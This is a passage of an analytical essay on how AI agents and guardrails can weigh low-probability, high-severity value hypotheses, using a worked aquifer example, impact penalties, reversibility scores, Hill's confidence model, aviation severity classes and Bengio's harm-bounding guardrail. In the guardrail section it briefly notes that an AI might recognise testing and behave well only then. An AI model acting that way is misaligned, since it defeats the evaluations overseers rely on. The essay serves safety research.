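A designer can avoid the comparison by defining harm in terms of events, without using the hypotheses' estimates of its size. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on insuring agents' actions, defines side effects this way. Under its definition, an action has a side effect if, compared with doing nothing, it changes a designated part of the outside world, such as a ledger or a legal commitment, and the agent cannot freely reverse the change by itself within set limits of time and cost. A guardrail proposed by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues also treats harm as something that either happens or doesn't.

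For the aquifer, harm might mean lowering the water table so far that rain would not restore it within ten years. The system could require a probability of 0.01 from ordinary hypotheses, and only 0.001 from a hypothesis that condemns an action because it does this harm. H3 gets in at 0.003. H4 gets no concession, because slow pumping doesn't cause the defined harm, and raising its −10¹² to −10²⁴ would make no difference. (A cap on severity scores, which some propose as a defence against invented catastrophes, limits such claims in a similar way.)

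The drawback is that the definition settles in advance a question the hypotheses were supposed to leave open. An unlisted harm has a severity of zero, even if it is terrible under a probable hypothesis, and ruining one well scores the same as ruining the whole aquifer. A scale with more levels can reduce the second problem. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the actions of AI agents by whether the environment offers a way to undo them, whether they reach beyond the user's own objects, and whether they grant anyone new access or capability. But its levels are ordinal and don't measure how much worse one level is than the next, so a designer who wants to multiply severity by probability still has to choose a number for each level.

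### Irreversibility is not the same as size

Economists studied irreversibility separately from the size of a loss. *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016) credits Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher with the idea of quasi-option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open when better information may arrive before the choice has to be made. In 1974 they were studying economic activities with uncertain and possibly irreversible effects on the environment, but they acknowledged that the idea applies wherever uncertainty, information and irreversibility are all involved. In the same year, Claude Henry described a related "irreversibility effect" in investment decisions.

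In a simple case, the value of keeping the choice open is

option value = E[max V(a) after learning] − max E[V(a)] now

where E is the average over what the agent might learn, and max picks the best action. Suppose that next year the district can use the aquifer for farming, worth 10, or keep it as a drinking-water reserve. The reserve is worth 20 on one hypothesis and 0 on another, each with probability 0.5, and a survey of residents will show which is right. Without the survey, both uses have an expected worth of 10. With it, the district picks the reserve half the time and farming the other half, for an average of 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15. The option value is 5. If fast pumping this year would make the water permanently undrinkable, the system should avoid it unless it earns at least 5 points more than the alternative this year. No outcome in this example is worse than zero, so a score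 based on losses below zero would find nothing to worry about.

*Metis AI* (2026) applies the idea to AI systems and argues that standard expected-value optimisation systematically underweights the ability to act differently later, because it treats a decision as a one-off calculation. This criticism is fair for the one-season aquifer calculations but less fair for expected value in general, since an agent that plans over both years and anticipates the survey will count the 5 points.

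Option value also disappears when no useful information is coming. *The value of hedging against energy storage uncertainties when designing energy parks* (2025) makes a similar point about investments, where additional options add value only if new information would lead the decision-maker to use one of them. This is awkward for H3, because a system that expects only the farmers' ratings, which cannot separate H3 from H2, gains no option value by delaying. The prospect of learning also does not always make present caution better. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) found that it does so for every possible source of information only within what appears to be a restricted class of preferences.

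AI researchers turned the loss of options into a penalty. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces the idea to work in 2019 by Krakovna and colleagues, who penalised agents for making states unreachable, and to a 2021 method by Grinsztajn and colleagues that learns which actions are reversible from the order in which observations usually occur. The first approach, relative reachability, compares what the agent can still reach with what it could have reached otherwise. Attainable utility preservation, due to Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. As Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, set it out, the designers choose a list of auxiliary goals and measure how far an action changes the agent's ability to pursue each one:

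penalty(a) = Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(wait)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(wait)

Here Qᵢ(a) is the most the agent could achieve on goal i after taking action a. For example, the goals might be irrigation, drinking water and a healthy wetland, with attainable values of 10, 20 and 5 after waiting. If fast pumping leaves values of 10, 0 and 0, its penalty is 25 ÷ 35, or 0.71.

The divisor is meant to handle the auxiliary goals' lack of a fixed unit, which is another form of the original difficulty, but it only partly succeeds. Doubling the numbers for all three goals leaves the penalty unchanged, but multiplying the drinking-water numbers alone by 0.01 lowers it to 5.2 ÷ 15.2, or 0.34. The penalty also counts both gains and losses, so an action that greatly improved the drinking water would score as high-impact. Overman and Bayati explain that counting both helps avoid giving the agent an incentive to manipulate or preserve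 particular capabilities. However, it makes the penalty a poor severity score without some adjustment.

Two more recent papers, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), measure what people can still do, rather than what the agent can do, by the range of possible goals people could attain. The system doesn't have to learn anyone's actual goals, which both papers treat as changeable and impossible to identify from the evidence, so the measure suits an agent with conflicting value hypotheses. But someone still has to decide how much weight each possible goal gets, because otherwise losing the ability to drain the aquifer counts as just as serious as losing the ability to drink from it.

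The other direction concerns AI agents that use software tools. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classes an action as irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or the compensation costs too much. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) relies on reversibility declarations made for each tool in advance, in a shared vocabulary. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores an action's reversibility between 0 and 1 before the agent acts. Its program looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the action, scores each step using hand-written rules, and takes the lowest score. A step that restores the earlier state exactly keeps its full confidence weight, a step that only compensates loses a fraction for what it cannot recover, and an irreversible step scores 0. With a weight of 0.9 and a loss of 0.2, a compensating step scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is below the required 0.80, so the program blocks the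 action.

Kang and colleagues tested this with six language models on simulated customer-service tasks in three domains. Average task reward rose in eight of the eighteen model-domain combinations. In the airline domain it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for the four weaker models and fell for the two stronger ones. In the retail domain one of the stronger models fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The researchers caution that task reward does not directly measure prevented harm, and that the comparison cannot separate the effect of searching for an undo sequence from the effect of blocking more actions. Used as a measure of severity, the reversibility score also ignores how much is at stake, so irreversible payments of one dollar and one million dollars both score 0. An agent can use permanence to judge how much to learn before acting, but it still needs some estimate of size to know whether the action matters.

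### Worse than what?

Both kinds of measure need a baseline, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares three. The first is the starting state, but an agent measured against it is penalised for changes it did not cause, such as a drought. The second is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The third is the result of doing nothing at the current step. The paper favours the third because it avoids penalising one action's effects repeatedly and gives inaction a penalty of zero. However, once the fast pumps are running, leaving them on counts as doing nothing and so carries no penalty.

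In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues define catastrophic performance using two reference points. The upper one, contemporary value, represents the designer's position before anyone deploys an AI. It is the best expected worth of any policy chosen without information about the environment or the designer's preferences. Their example is an untrained robot that falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The lower one, primordial value, is the best expected worth the designer gets from a fully informed agent that optimises a reward function unrelated to her preferences. Such an agent would rearrange the world in pursuit of something arbitrary. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold that the designer sets between the two, at least half a standard deviation above primordial value.

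This implies a baseline close to the second of the three above. For an electricity grid, contemporary value is the worth of running it under current human management, including any storms and breakdowns the managers would have faced anyway.

Marklund and colleagues work with a single true reward function, bounded between −1 and 1, and do not compare hypotheses. But their two reference points, contemporary and primordial value, could fix a scale for each hypothesis. An action's severity would be the drop it causes from contemporary value, divided by the drop from contemporary to primordial value. Suppose that under H3 a world rearranged for an arbitrary purpose is worth −2000. Fast pumping then has a severity of 1000 ÷ 2000 = 0.5, and multiplying H3's numbers by 0.01 leaves it at 0.5. If such a world is worth −500 under the noise hypothesis, the noise of the pumps scores 0.002, so it still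 counts as only a nuisance. Adding the option to drain the wetland changes neither score, because the reference points don't depend on which actions are available.

The ratio alone doesn't limit the severity of H4, because whoever invents the hypothesis can make the severity as large as they like by saying that slow pumping is far worse than the rearranged world. Limiting it would take a bound like the one Marklund and colleagues place on the true reward. If contemporary value is the value of what happens when the system waits, then waiting can never fall below it, so H5 has a severity of zero however much harm waiting does under H5. That excludes invented threats, but it would also exclude real ones, such as a dam that will fail unless the system opens a valve.

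## Thresholds that fall as the possible harm grows

A designer who has settled on a severity score, in a unit she is willing to defend, can use it in a stakes-scaled threshold. The simplest is the product rule, which has already admitted H3 with a product of 3. Besides every hypothesis above the ordinary cutoff of 0.01, it admits any for which

P(H) × s(H) ≥ k

where s(H) is the largest loss that any available action brings under H, and k is a number the designer chooses. Dividing by s(H) gives a probability threshold of k/s(H). With k = 1, a loss of 100 leaves the threshold at 0.01, a loss of 1000 lowers it to 0.001, and a loss of 10,000 lowers it to 0.0001.

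Cohen and Hutter's β could not admit H3 without also admitting the more probable hypothesis that slow pumping is a slight nuisance. The product rule solves this problem by leaving out the nuisance hypothesis, whose probability of 0.004 and loss of 1 give a product of only 0.004.

### Severity counts twice

Under the product rule, the −1000 affects the choice twice. It helps H3 qualify for the worst-case set, and then it becomes the minimum for fast pumping, with no discount for its low probability. Expected value uses the −1000 once, multiplied by 0.003.

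The double count makes the system more cautious than it would be if it maximized expected value when a hypothesis only just passes. Suppose H3 had a probability of 0.001, with H1 and H2 sharing the rest in their old proportions. Its product would be exactly 1, so the system would admit it and pump slowly, even though fast pumping would have a higher expected value (about 8.70, compared with 7.80 for slow pumping).

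The rule also ignores what is lost by taking precautions. Suppose the slow pumps are out of order, so the system can only pump fast or wait. H3 still has a product of 3, so the system waits and gives up an expected value of 6.68. It would wait even if fast pumping saved the district's whole harvest and was worth 500 under H1, because a better outcome under H1 can't raise the minimum set by H3.

### A threshold based on the cost of precaution

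A better threshold compares the harm with the cost of avoiding it. Take two options, a risky one and a precaution, and a hypothesis H with probability p on which the risky option does harm. If H is false, the precaution is needless and costs c. If H is true, the precaution averts a harm of L. The precaution has the higher expected value when

p × L > (1 − p) × c

and rearranging this gives the cost-ratio threshold:

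p* = c / (c + L)

When the choice is between fast and slow pumping, c, the average loss from a false alarm over H1 and H2, is about 1.90, and L is 1006. So p* is 1.90 ÷ 1007.90, or about 0.0019, and H3 passes because its probability is 0.003. If the slow pumps are broken and the only precaution is to wait, c rises to about 9.71, L is 1000, and p* is about 0.0096. H3 then fails, and the system pumps fast.

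Both results match the expected-value choice. This always happens when there are two options and admitting the hypothesis determines which one is chosen. The precaution's advantage in expected value is pL − (1 − p)c, which is zero at p* and positive above it. In the aquifer example, maximin picks the precaution when H3 is in the set and the risky option when it is out, so admitting H3 above p* gives the same choice as expected value. When L is much larger than c, p* is close to c/L, so the threshold is nearly the product rule with k set to the cost of the precaution.

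Even if the threshold only reproduces expected value, one reason to use it instead of computing expected value directly is that the system doesn't need an exact probability for H3. It only needs to judge whether that probability is above or below about 1 in 530.

The agreement can fail when there are three options. Suppose slow pumping is worth −1 under H3 instead of 6. The threshold for fast against slow pumping is still about 0.0019, so the system admits H3. But the minimum for slow pumping is now −1, so the system waits, giving up an expected value of 7.78 to avoid a 0.003 chance of losing one point. It admitted H3 because of what H3 implies about fast pumping, then used it to reject slow pumping as well. Admitting H3 only for the comparison between fast and slow pumping would avoid this, but an agent that decides admission separately for every pair of actions is indirectly maximising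 expected value.

Whether a hypothesis passes a threshold also depends on how finely the system divides its hypotheses. Suppose H3 is split into three hypotheses, each with a probability of 0.001. Fast pumping is worth −1000 under each, but they differ on whether the damage matters because of drinking water, the wetland or future farmers. None reaches the threshold of 0.0019, so the system admits none and pumps fast, although together they are as probable as H3 was and expected value still favours slow pumping. The product rule with k = 1 fails in the same way if H3 is split equally into four. The remedy is to add up the probabilities of hypotheses that count against an action for similar reasons before applying the threshold.

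### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science have debated thresholds like these since the 1950s under the name of inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that because evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be, he argued, depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should want more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. In the notation above, L is far larger for the drug, so a much smaller probability of error is enough to withhold acceptance.

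Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and leave the decision to whoever has to act. One hypothesis may bear on many decisions with different stakes, so no single threshold suits them all. The evidence that a batch of vaccine is safe might be strong enough to justify giving it to animals but not to children.

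Rudner had already considered a view like this and objected that reporting a probability means accepting a hypothesis about what the probability is, which could also be mistaken. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas extended the argument to choices scientists make long before they report anything. In her main example, studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in rats, pathologists who examined the same liver slides disagreed about which growths were malignant. Counting borderline growths as malignant tends to overstate the danger, while counting them as benign tends to understate it. Douglas argued that scientists should consider the consequences of each error when they handle such cases.

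An agent that averages over its whole posterior follows Jeffrey's advice, because it keeps H3 at probability 0.003 and never has to accept or reject it. Building a worst-case set does involve accepting and rejecting hypotheses in Rudner's sense, since maximin ignores the probabilities of the hypotheses in the set. If the agent's probabilities are trustworthy, Jeffrey's policy seems better. The case for thresholds that fall as the stakes rise is stronger when the probabilities are doubtful, and when the agent would rely on a rough estimate for a small decision but not for a grave one.

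### Hill's confidence model

The economist Brian Hill built a decision rule for this situation. In *Confidence and decision* (2013), he imagines a regional governor who must decide whether to allow a factory whose fumes could damage nearby maize. The governor's experts disagree somewhat, but a probability of at most 10⁻⁵ that the fumes reach the fields represents their views fairly well, and he approves the factory. That project falls through, and someone proposes growing genetically modified maize on the same land. The pollen is as likely to reach the other fields as the fumes were, but the benefits and the possible harm are both a thousand times larger. The governor hesitates because he was sure enough of the estimate to rely on it for the factory, but not for a decision with these stakes.

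Hill turns the governor's attitude into a maxim, that a belief needs more confidence behind it to play a role in a decision when the stakes are higher. The model has three parts:

- A confidence ranking, which is a family of sets of probability measures, each set containing the smaller ones. (A probability measure assigns a probability to every event under consideration.) The agent holds a judgement at a given level of confidence if it is true of every measure in the corresponding set. Larger sets represent higher confidence, because fewer judgements are true of everything in them.
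- A cautiousness coefficient, D, which assigns one of these sets to each level of stakes. Higher stakes never get a smaller set.
- A decision rule that uses the set D picks out. Hill mainly studies maximin expected utility, which finds an action's lowest expected value over the measures in the set and picks the action whose lowest expected value is highest.

For an action f, this gives

value of f = min Σ p(s) × u(f(s)), with p ranging over D(σ(f))

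Here s is a possible state of the world, u(f(s)) is the worth of the action's result in that state, and σ(f) is the stakes. Hill takes the stakes to be the worth of the action's worst possible result with its sign reversed, so if the worst possible result is a loss of 1000, the stakes are 1000.

Classical confidence intervals are a simple example. Suppose data on a reactor component give a 95% interval for its probability of failure of 0.0002 to 0.0005, and a 99% interval of 0.00005 to 0.00065. At 95% confidence, the agent can rely on the probability being below 0.0005, but at 99% it can rely only on the probability being below 0.00065. An engineer with the same data might use the 95% interval for a smelting plant and the 99.9% interval for a nuclear installation.

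Hill tests the idea on an urn with a million balls, each red or blue. The governor knows for certain that at least one ball and at most 10,000 balls are red. His advisers, who are experts on urns but have not counted the balls, estimate that at most ten are red. The probability of drawing red is therefore at most 0.01 given what he knows for certain, and at most 10⁻⁵ if he trusts his advisers. He considers two bets and, for simplicity, values each dollar equally.

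| Bet | If blue | If red | Value with P(red) = 0.01 | Value with P(red) = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| f | $10 million | −$1,000 million | −$100,000 | $9,989,900 |
| g | $10,000 | −$1 million | −$100 | $9,989.90 |

Bet f could lose a billion dollars, so D assigns it the large set based only on what is known for certain. The governor values f at −$100,000 and refuses it. Bet g could lose a million dollars, so D assigns it the smaller set based on the advisers' estimate. The governor values g at $9,989.90 and accepts it.

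No rule with a fixed set of probabilities can produce this pair of choices, because f is a thousand times g. The governor breaks even on both bets when the probability of red is 10 ÷ 1010, or about 0.0099. This is the cost-ratio threshold with c = 10 and L = 1000, and it stays the same when c and L grow in proportion. It depends on the size of the harm relative to the cost of precaution, whereas Hill's rule also depends on the absolute size of the stakes.

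Hill proves that the rule follows from a set of conditions on preferences that differ from those behind ordinary maximin expected utility mainly in how they treat changes in the stakes. The ordinary theory requires preferences to stay the same when everything at stake is multiplied by a positive number. Hill requires only that raising the stakes never make an uncertain option look better against a sure one, and that lowering them never make it look worse. Someone who would pay $12.50 to avoid a possible loss of $50 must therefore also be willing to pay $250 to avoid a possible loss of $1000 from the same event. But someone who would pay the $250 may still choose to risk losing $50 rather than pay $12.50.

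This freedom causes a problem when small decisions add up. A thousand bets like g on the same draw amount to f. A governor who judges each bet by itself would accept all of them and end up with f, which he would have refused as a single bet. He can prevent this by counting the bets he already holds when he works out the stakes. In a variant that Hill describes, the governor stops relying on his advisers once he could lose more than $10 million, so he would accept ten bets and refuse the eleventh. An AI system that draws a little water at a time would likewise have to assess the total it draws over the season.

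Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, argues that letting the stakes affect the choice of probabilities does not expose the agent to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Unlike Peden and colleagues' Alpha Cut agent, Hill's agent can't overpay for a pair of opposite bets on one coin toss. Every set of probability measures in its ranking contains the smallest set, so the agent never pays more for a bet than the bet's expected value under any measure in that smallest set. Under any one such measure, a bet that pays 1 on heads and a bet that pays 1 on tails are together worth 1.

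### Widening the set or jumping the queue

We can apply Hill's model to the aquifer by treating H1, H2 and H3 as the possible states and supposing that the system is unsure of its posterior. Its best estimate of H3's probability is 0.001, but it can't confidently rule out anything up to 0.005. On the best estimate, fast pumping has the higher expected value, 8.70 against 7.80 for slow pumping. But fast pumping could lose 1000, so D assigns it the wider set of probabilities, and its lowest expected value, at 0.005, is about 4.66. Slow pumping has no possible loss and stays at about 7.80 on either set, so the system pumps slowly.

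Hill's rule also counts severity twice, because the −1000 widens the set and then enters the expected value. But it always multiplies the loss by a probability, so including H3 lowers the value of fast pumping from 8.70 to 4.66, whereas the product rule lowers it to −1000. With Hill's rule, a large enough benefit under H1 could still outweigh the loss.

The two rules also admit possibilities in different orders. The product rule admits H3 ahead of a more probable hypothesis if H3 predicts enough harm. Hill's rule admits more measures when the stakes are higher, but always in order of plausibility, regardless of how much harm each one predicts.

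This ordering works well because Hill's agent averages over hypotheses within each measure. Under the measure that gives the nuisance hypothesis a probability of 0.004, the nuisance barely changes the value of slow pumping. If a designer instead took the worst single hypothesis and only raised β with the stakes, the nuisance would be admitted before H3 and the system would wait, as it did before. Taking the minimum over single hypotheses causes this problem. The product rule fixes it by admitting more severe hypotheses ahead of more probable ones, but an agent that averages first doesn't have the problem.

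An older proposal from philosophy is very close to Hill's. Gärdenfors and Sahlin (1982), in *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making*, also replace a single probability measure with a set and choose by maximin expected utility. Weirich explains in *Risk's Place in Decision Rules* that their agent begins with every measure that its information does not rule out. It ranks these measures by reliability, which depends on the weight of the evidence behind them, and drops those below a threshold. The procedure reduces to plain maximin when the agent has no relevant information and to expected value when it has full information.

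In this procedure, Weirich distinguishes epistemic risk, the risk of discarding the correct probability measure, from pragmatic risk, the risk of a bad outcome. The agent chooses how much epistemic risk to take by setting the reliability threshold. A higher threshold increases this risk because it leaves fewer measures. The agent cannot choose how much pragmatic risk to take, because maximin fixes the degree of caution towards the remaining measures. Gärdenfors and Sahlin let the threshold depend on the agent's attitude to risk in the decision at hand, but according to Hill they give no formal account of how it should vary between decisions. The cautiousness coefficient formally specifies this variation, though someone still has to choose the coefficient.

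Weirich prefers a more permissive rule from the statistician I. J. Good, which allows any action that maximises expected value under at least one measure in the set. If the probability of H3 can be anywhere between 0.001 and 0.005, Good's rule permits both fast and slow pumping, since each is best somewhere in that range. Weirich would account for caution by treating exposure to risk as part of the outcome, so an agent averse to relying on doubtful probabilities would subtract something from the value of every result of fast pumping. A deduction of more than about 0.9 points would rule out fast pumping. The agent must still decide how large the deduction should be, but the reason for caution remains visible among the agent's values.

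Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, considers an agent that forms no preference when its confidence falls short of what the stakes require. It would be undecided between fast and slow pumping, because neither is better under every measure in the wide set. If it has to choose, it can use only the beliefs that are firm enough for the stakes, or it can go on a hunch and use all its beliefs, however weak. The first policy leads to slow pumping if the agent applies maximin to the wide set, while a hunch based on the best estimate leads to fast pumping.

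### Who decides how much is at stake

Hill argues that the model suits public decisions because it separates beliefs from attitudes to uncertainty. Suppose Ann and Bob have the same confidence ranking and know nothing about the mix of black and white balls in an urn. For a bet with a billion dollars at stake, Ann uses every probability of drawing black from 0 to 1, while Bob uses only those from 0.25 to 0.75. They hold the same beliefs, but Bob is more willing to act on beliefs he holds with limited confidence. Hill proposes that experts supply the confidence ranking and policymakers set the cautiousness coefficient.

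This resembles Jeffrey's division of labour, except that the expert reports a family of nested sets instead of a single probability. An expert asked for one interval has to choose its width. A narrower interval is more informative but more likely to be wrong, so her choice partly reflects how much she minds being wrong. If she reports the whole family, she doesn't have to make that choice on the policymaker's behalf. Douglas's objection still has some force, because the way pathologists classify borderline slides affects every set in the family.

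The division is harder to maintain when the hypotheses concern values. Hill allows many ways of measuring stakes, but computes them from the decision-maker's utility function and assumes that she is fully confident in it. The aquifer system has no such function. Fast pumping has no possible loss under H1 but a loss of 1000 under H3, so the system would have to know which hypothesis is right before it could determine how much confidence the decision requires.

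A severity-weighted rule could use the worst loss that any hypothesis assigns to an action, but then H4 and H5 would make nearly every decision count as high-stakes in the extreme. It could instead average the losses over the posterior. The average for fast pumping is only 3, so the product rule with k = 1 would set a threshold of about 0.33, which is above the ordinary cutoff and would not help admit H3.

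Computing the stakes only from hypotheses already in the set makes the rule circular. If the system starts with H1 and H2, no action causes a loss under either hypothesis, so the threshold stays at 0.01 and H3 stays out. If it starts with H3 in the set, the stakes are 1000, the threshold is 0.001, and H3 stays in. Both sets satisfy the rule, so the result depends on which hypotheses the system starts with.

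The comparisons between value scales discussed earlier could reduce the disagreement, but they leave some judgements to the designer. It may be most practical for someone outside the system to define the severity levels in advance and accept that doing so settles part of the dispute about values.

### Severity classes in aircraft certification

Aviation regulators have set thresholds this way for decades. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, sets out a way for manufacturers to show that a large aeroplane's systems are safe enough. It sorts failures into five classes by their effects, and the permitted probability falls as the effects get worse. Its terms match those of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency.

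| Class | Typical effects | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly lower safety margins, some discomfort | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly lower safety margins, possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Much lower safety margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
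| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

These limits apply to the probability that something fails, not to the probability that a theory of value is correct. But they also get stricter as the possible harm grows. A failure with a probability of 10⁻⁸ is acceptable if it is hazardous but not if it is catastrophic. Each step up from minor lowers the limit by a factor of 100, which under a strict product rule would imply that each class is a hundred times as bad as the one before. The FAA does not claim this, and it defines multiple deaths as two or more, so a failure that kills two people faces the same limit as one that kills three hundred.

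The catastrophic limit comes from British work on Concorde in the 1960s. Regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of them. They concluded that the combined probability of such system failures should be below 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Checking that total for every aircraft was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the total equally, which gives 10⁻⁹ for each.

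The same method would help the aquifer system with its divided hypotheses. If the system expects no more than ten hypotheses to rule out fast pumping, it can divide the cost-ratio threshold of 0.0019 by ten and admit any of them with a probability of at least 0.00019. This admits all three parts of H3, which have a probability of 0.001 each. But ten is a guess, as the hundred was, and if fewer hypotheses rule out fast pumping, the lower threshold makes the system more cautious than it needs to be.

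The limits in the table are also only part of the test. No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, however improbable the manufacturer calculates that fault to be, with narrow exceptions such as one so physically implausible that the regulator agrees it will never occur. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. The FAA generally considers calculation alone insufficient to show that a failure is extremely improbable, because the analysis is itself uncertain, and it asks manufacturers to justify their assumptions and data. For some evacuation equipment, it found that emergencies vary too much for anyone to determine a probability, so it drops the numerical test and requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability.

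## Weighting probability by harm in an AI guardrail

An AI guardrail applies a limit to each action just before the agent takes it, whereas aviation regulators apply their limits to a design before the aeroplane carries passengers. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes tests of a finished AI system as spot checks. They can reveal a danger but can't rule one out, because conditions in use may differ from those in the test, and a system might recognise that it is being tested and behave well only then. Nobody can test every input, but it may be feasible to assess whether one action is safe in one situation. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) try to do this with a probability that comes with a guarantee.

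### Choosing the theory that best explains a disaster

The guardrail has a list of theories. Each theory assigns probabilities to what the guardrail will observe and to whether a given action will cause harm in a given situation. Harm either happens or doesn't. The guardrail uses the theories to estimate the probability of harm and rejects the action if the estimate exceeds a limit, C.

Theories can disagree about what counts as harm as well as about what will happen, since the paper also means to guard against misreading the safety specification. We can therefore treat the aquifer's value hypotheses as theories. Suppose harm means the lasting loss of something that matters, C is 0.1, and the hypotheses give these probabilities of harm:

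| Hypothesis | Posterior | Harm from fast pumping | Posterior × harm | Harm from slow pumping | Posterior × harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| H1 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| H2 | 0.097 | 0.01 | 0.00097 | 0.001 | 0.000097 |
| H3 | 0.003 | 0.9 | 0.0027 | 0.001 | 0.000003 |
| H4 | one in a billion | 0.001 | about 10⁻¹² | 1 | 10⁻⁹ |

A guardrail that averages over the hypotheses adds up the products. For fast pumping the total is about 0.0046, far below C, so it allows the action. The severity-weighted guardrail uses the products differently:

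choose the τ that maximises P(τ | data) × P(harm | a, τ)

reject a if P(harm | a, τ) > C for that τ

Here τ is a theory and a is the action. The guardrail selects the theory with the largest product, then compares C with that theory's probability of harm, without multiplying that probability by the theory's posterior. For fast pumping, H3 has the largest product and its probability of harm is 0.9, so the guardrail rejects the action. For slow pumping, H1 has the largest product and its probability of harm is 0.001, so the guardrail allows it.

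By Bayes' rule, the product is proportional to the theory's probability given that the action did harm. The guardrail in effect identifies the theory that would be most probable if the action had done harm. If fast pumping did harm, H3 would have a probability of about 0.59.

Predicting a larger loss does not raise H4's product in this example. A theory's product is its posterior times its probability of harm, which cannot exceed 1, so the product cannot exceed the posterior.

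Bengio's February 2024 essay, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, contains an earlier version of the rule, which rejects an action if any theory's product exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.001, that version also rejects fast pumping (0.0027) and allows slow pumping (0.0009).

Choosing the hypothesis with the largest product, instead of applying a threshold to the product, can cause two odd mistakes that the 2024 version avoids. Suppose new evidence raises H1's estimate of the risk from fast pumping from 0.001 to 0.004. H1's product becomes 0.0036, which is larger than H3's, so the guardrail switches to H1. The guardrail's estimate of the risk then drops from 0.9 to 0.004, and it allows fast pumping even though the new evidence points to more danger. The guardrail can also reject slow pumping after it has been made safer. If engineers remove every risk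 included in H1, H2 and H3, only H4 has a product above zero. The guardrail then uses H4, which puts the probability of harm at 1, and rejects slow pumping.

Like the stakes-scaled thresholds, both versions allow fast pumping if the designer splits H3 into three theories with probability 0.001 each. Each theory's product of probability and harm is then 0.0009, which is below both the threshold of 0.001 and H2's product.

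### What the guarantee for independent data says

Bengio and colleagues first consider observations drawn independently from one unchanging distribution. They assume that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero, and that no two theories make the same predictions about the observations. They conclude in Proposition 3.3 that, with probability 1, the selected theory's probability of harm is at least as high as the true probability from some time onward.

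The proof is short. Under these assumptions, a theorem of Doob's implies that the posterior eventually concentrates on the true theory, τ*. Write h for a theory's probability of harm and τ̃ for the theory with the largest product. Once τ* is the most probable theory,

P(τ*) × h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ̃) × h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ*) × h(τ*)

The left-hand inequality holds because τ* is at least as probable as τ̃, and the right-hand one because τ̃ has the largest product. Dividing by P(τ*) gives h(τ̃) ≥ h(τ*).

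This is a weaker argument for severity weighting than it may look. By the time the guarantee applies, the truth is already the most probable theory, so a guardrail that simply used the most probable theory would get the probability of harm exactly right. If weighting by harm is worth doing, it is worth doing earlier, while the guardrail is still unsure. The proposition doesn't cover that period and gives no limit on how long it lasts. (The paper notes that a further assumption about variances would give a rate of convergence.)

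The guarantee also does not cover H2 and H3 if the farmers rate only slow pumping and waiting, because the two hypotheses then make identical predictions. Suppose H3 is true and the ratings gradually eliminate H1. The posterior settles at 0.97 for H2 and 0.03 for H3, so the guardrail uses H3 to judge fast pumping only if H3's probability of harm is more than about 32 times H2's. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, the ratio is 90 and the guardrail uses H3. If H2's probability of harm were 0.03 instead, the ratio would be 30, and the guardrail would use H2 and keep allowing fast pumping however many ratings it collected.

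The assumption that the true theory is on the list matters just as much. The paper gives the example of a fair coin and a learner who considers only two theories, one that the coin favours heads and the other that it favours tails by the same margin. If the margin is 60 to 40, each head multiplies the odds between the theories by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5. The odds never settle, and the learner becomes almost certain of each theory in turn, infinitely often. A guardrail in this position could become confident that an action is safe and then, after seeing more data, equally confident that it isn't.

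Bengio and colleagues prove the result for any bounded, non-negative quantity that the theories estimate, so h doesn't have to be a probability. A designer could use expected loss instead, which would distinguish a ruined well from a ruined aquifer. Unfortunately, this would also readmit H4, which was excluded because a probability of harm can't exceed 1. H4's expected loss from slow pumping is 10¹², which makes its product 1000, and no serious hypothesis comes close to that for slow pumping.

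### When the agent's own actions shape the data

An agent's observations are rarely independent draws, because they depend on its actions, which change as it learns. Without independence, the posterior probability of the true hypothesis may never approach 1, so the guardrail needs some other assurance that this hypothesis keeps a non-negligible weight.

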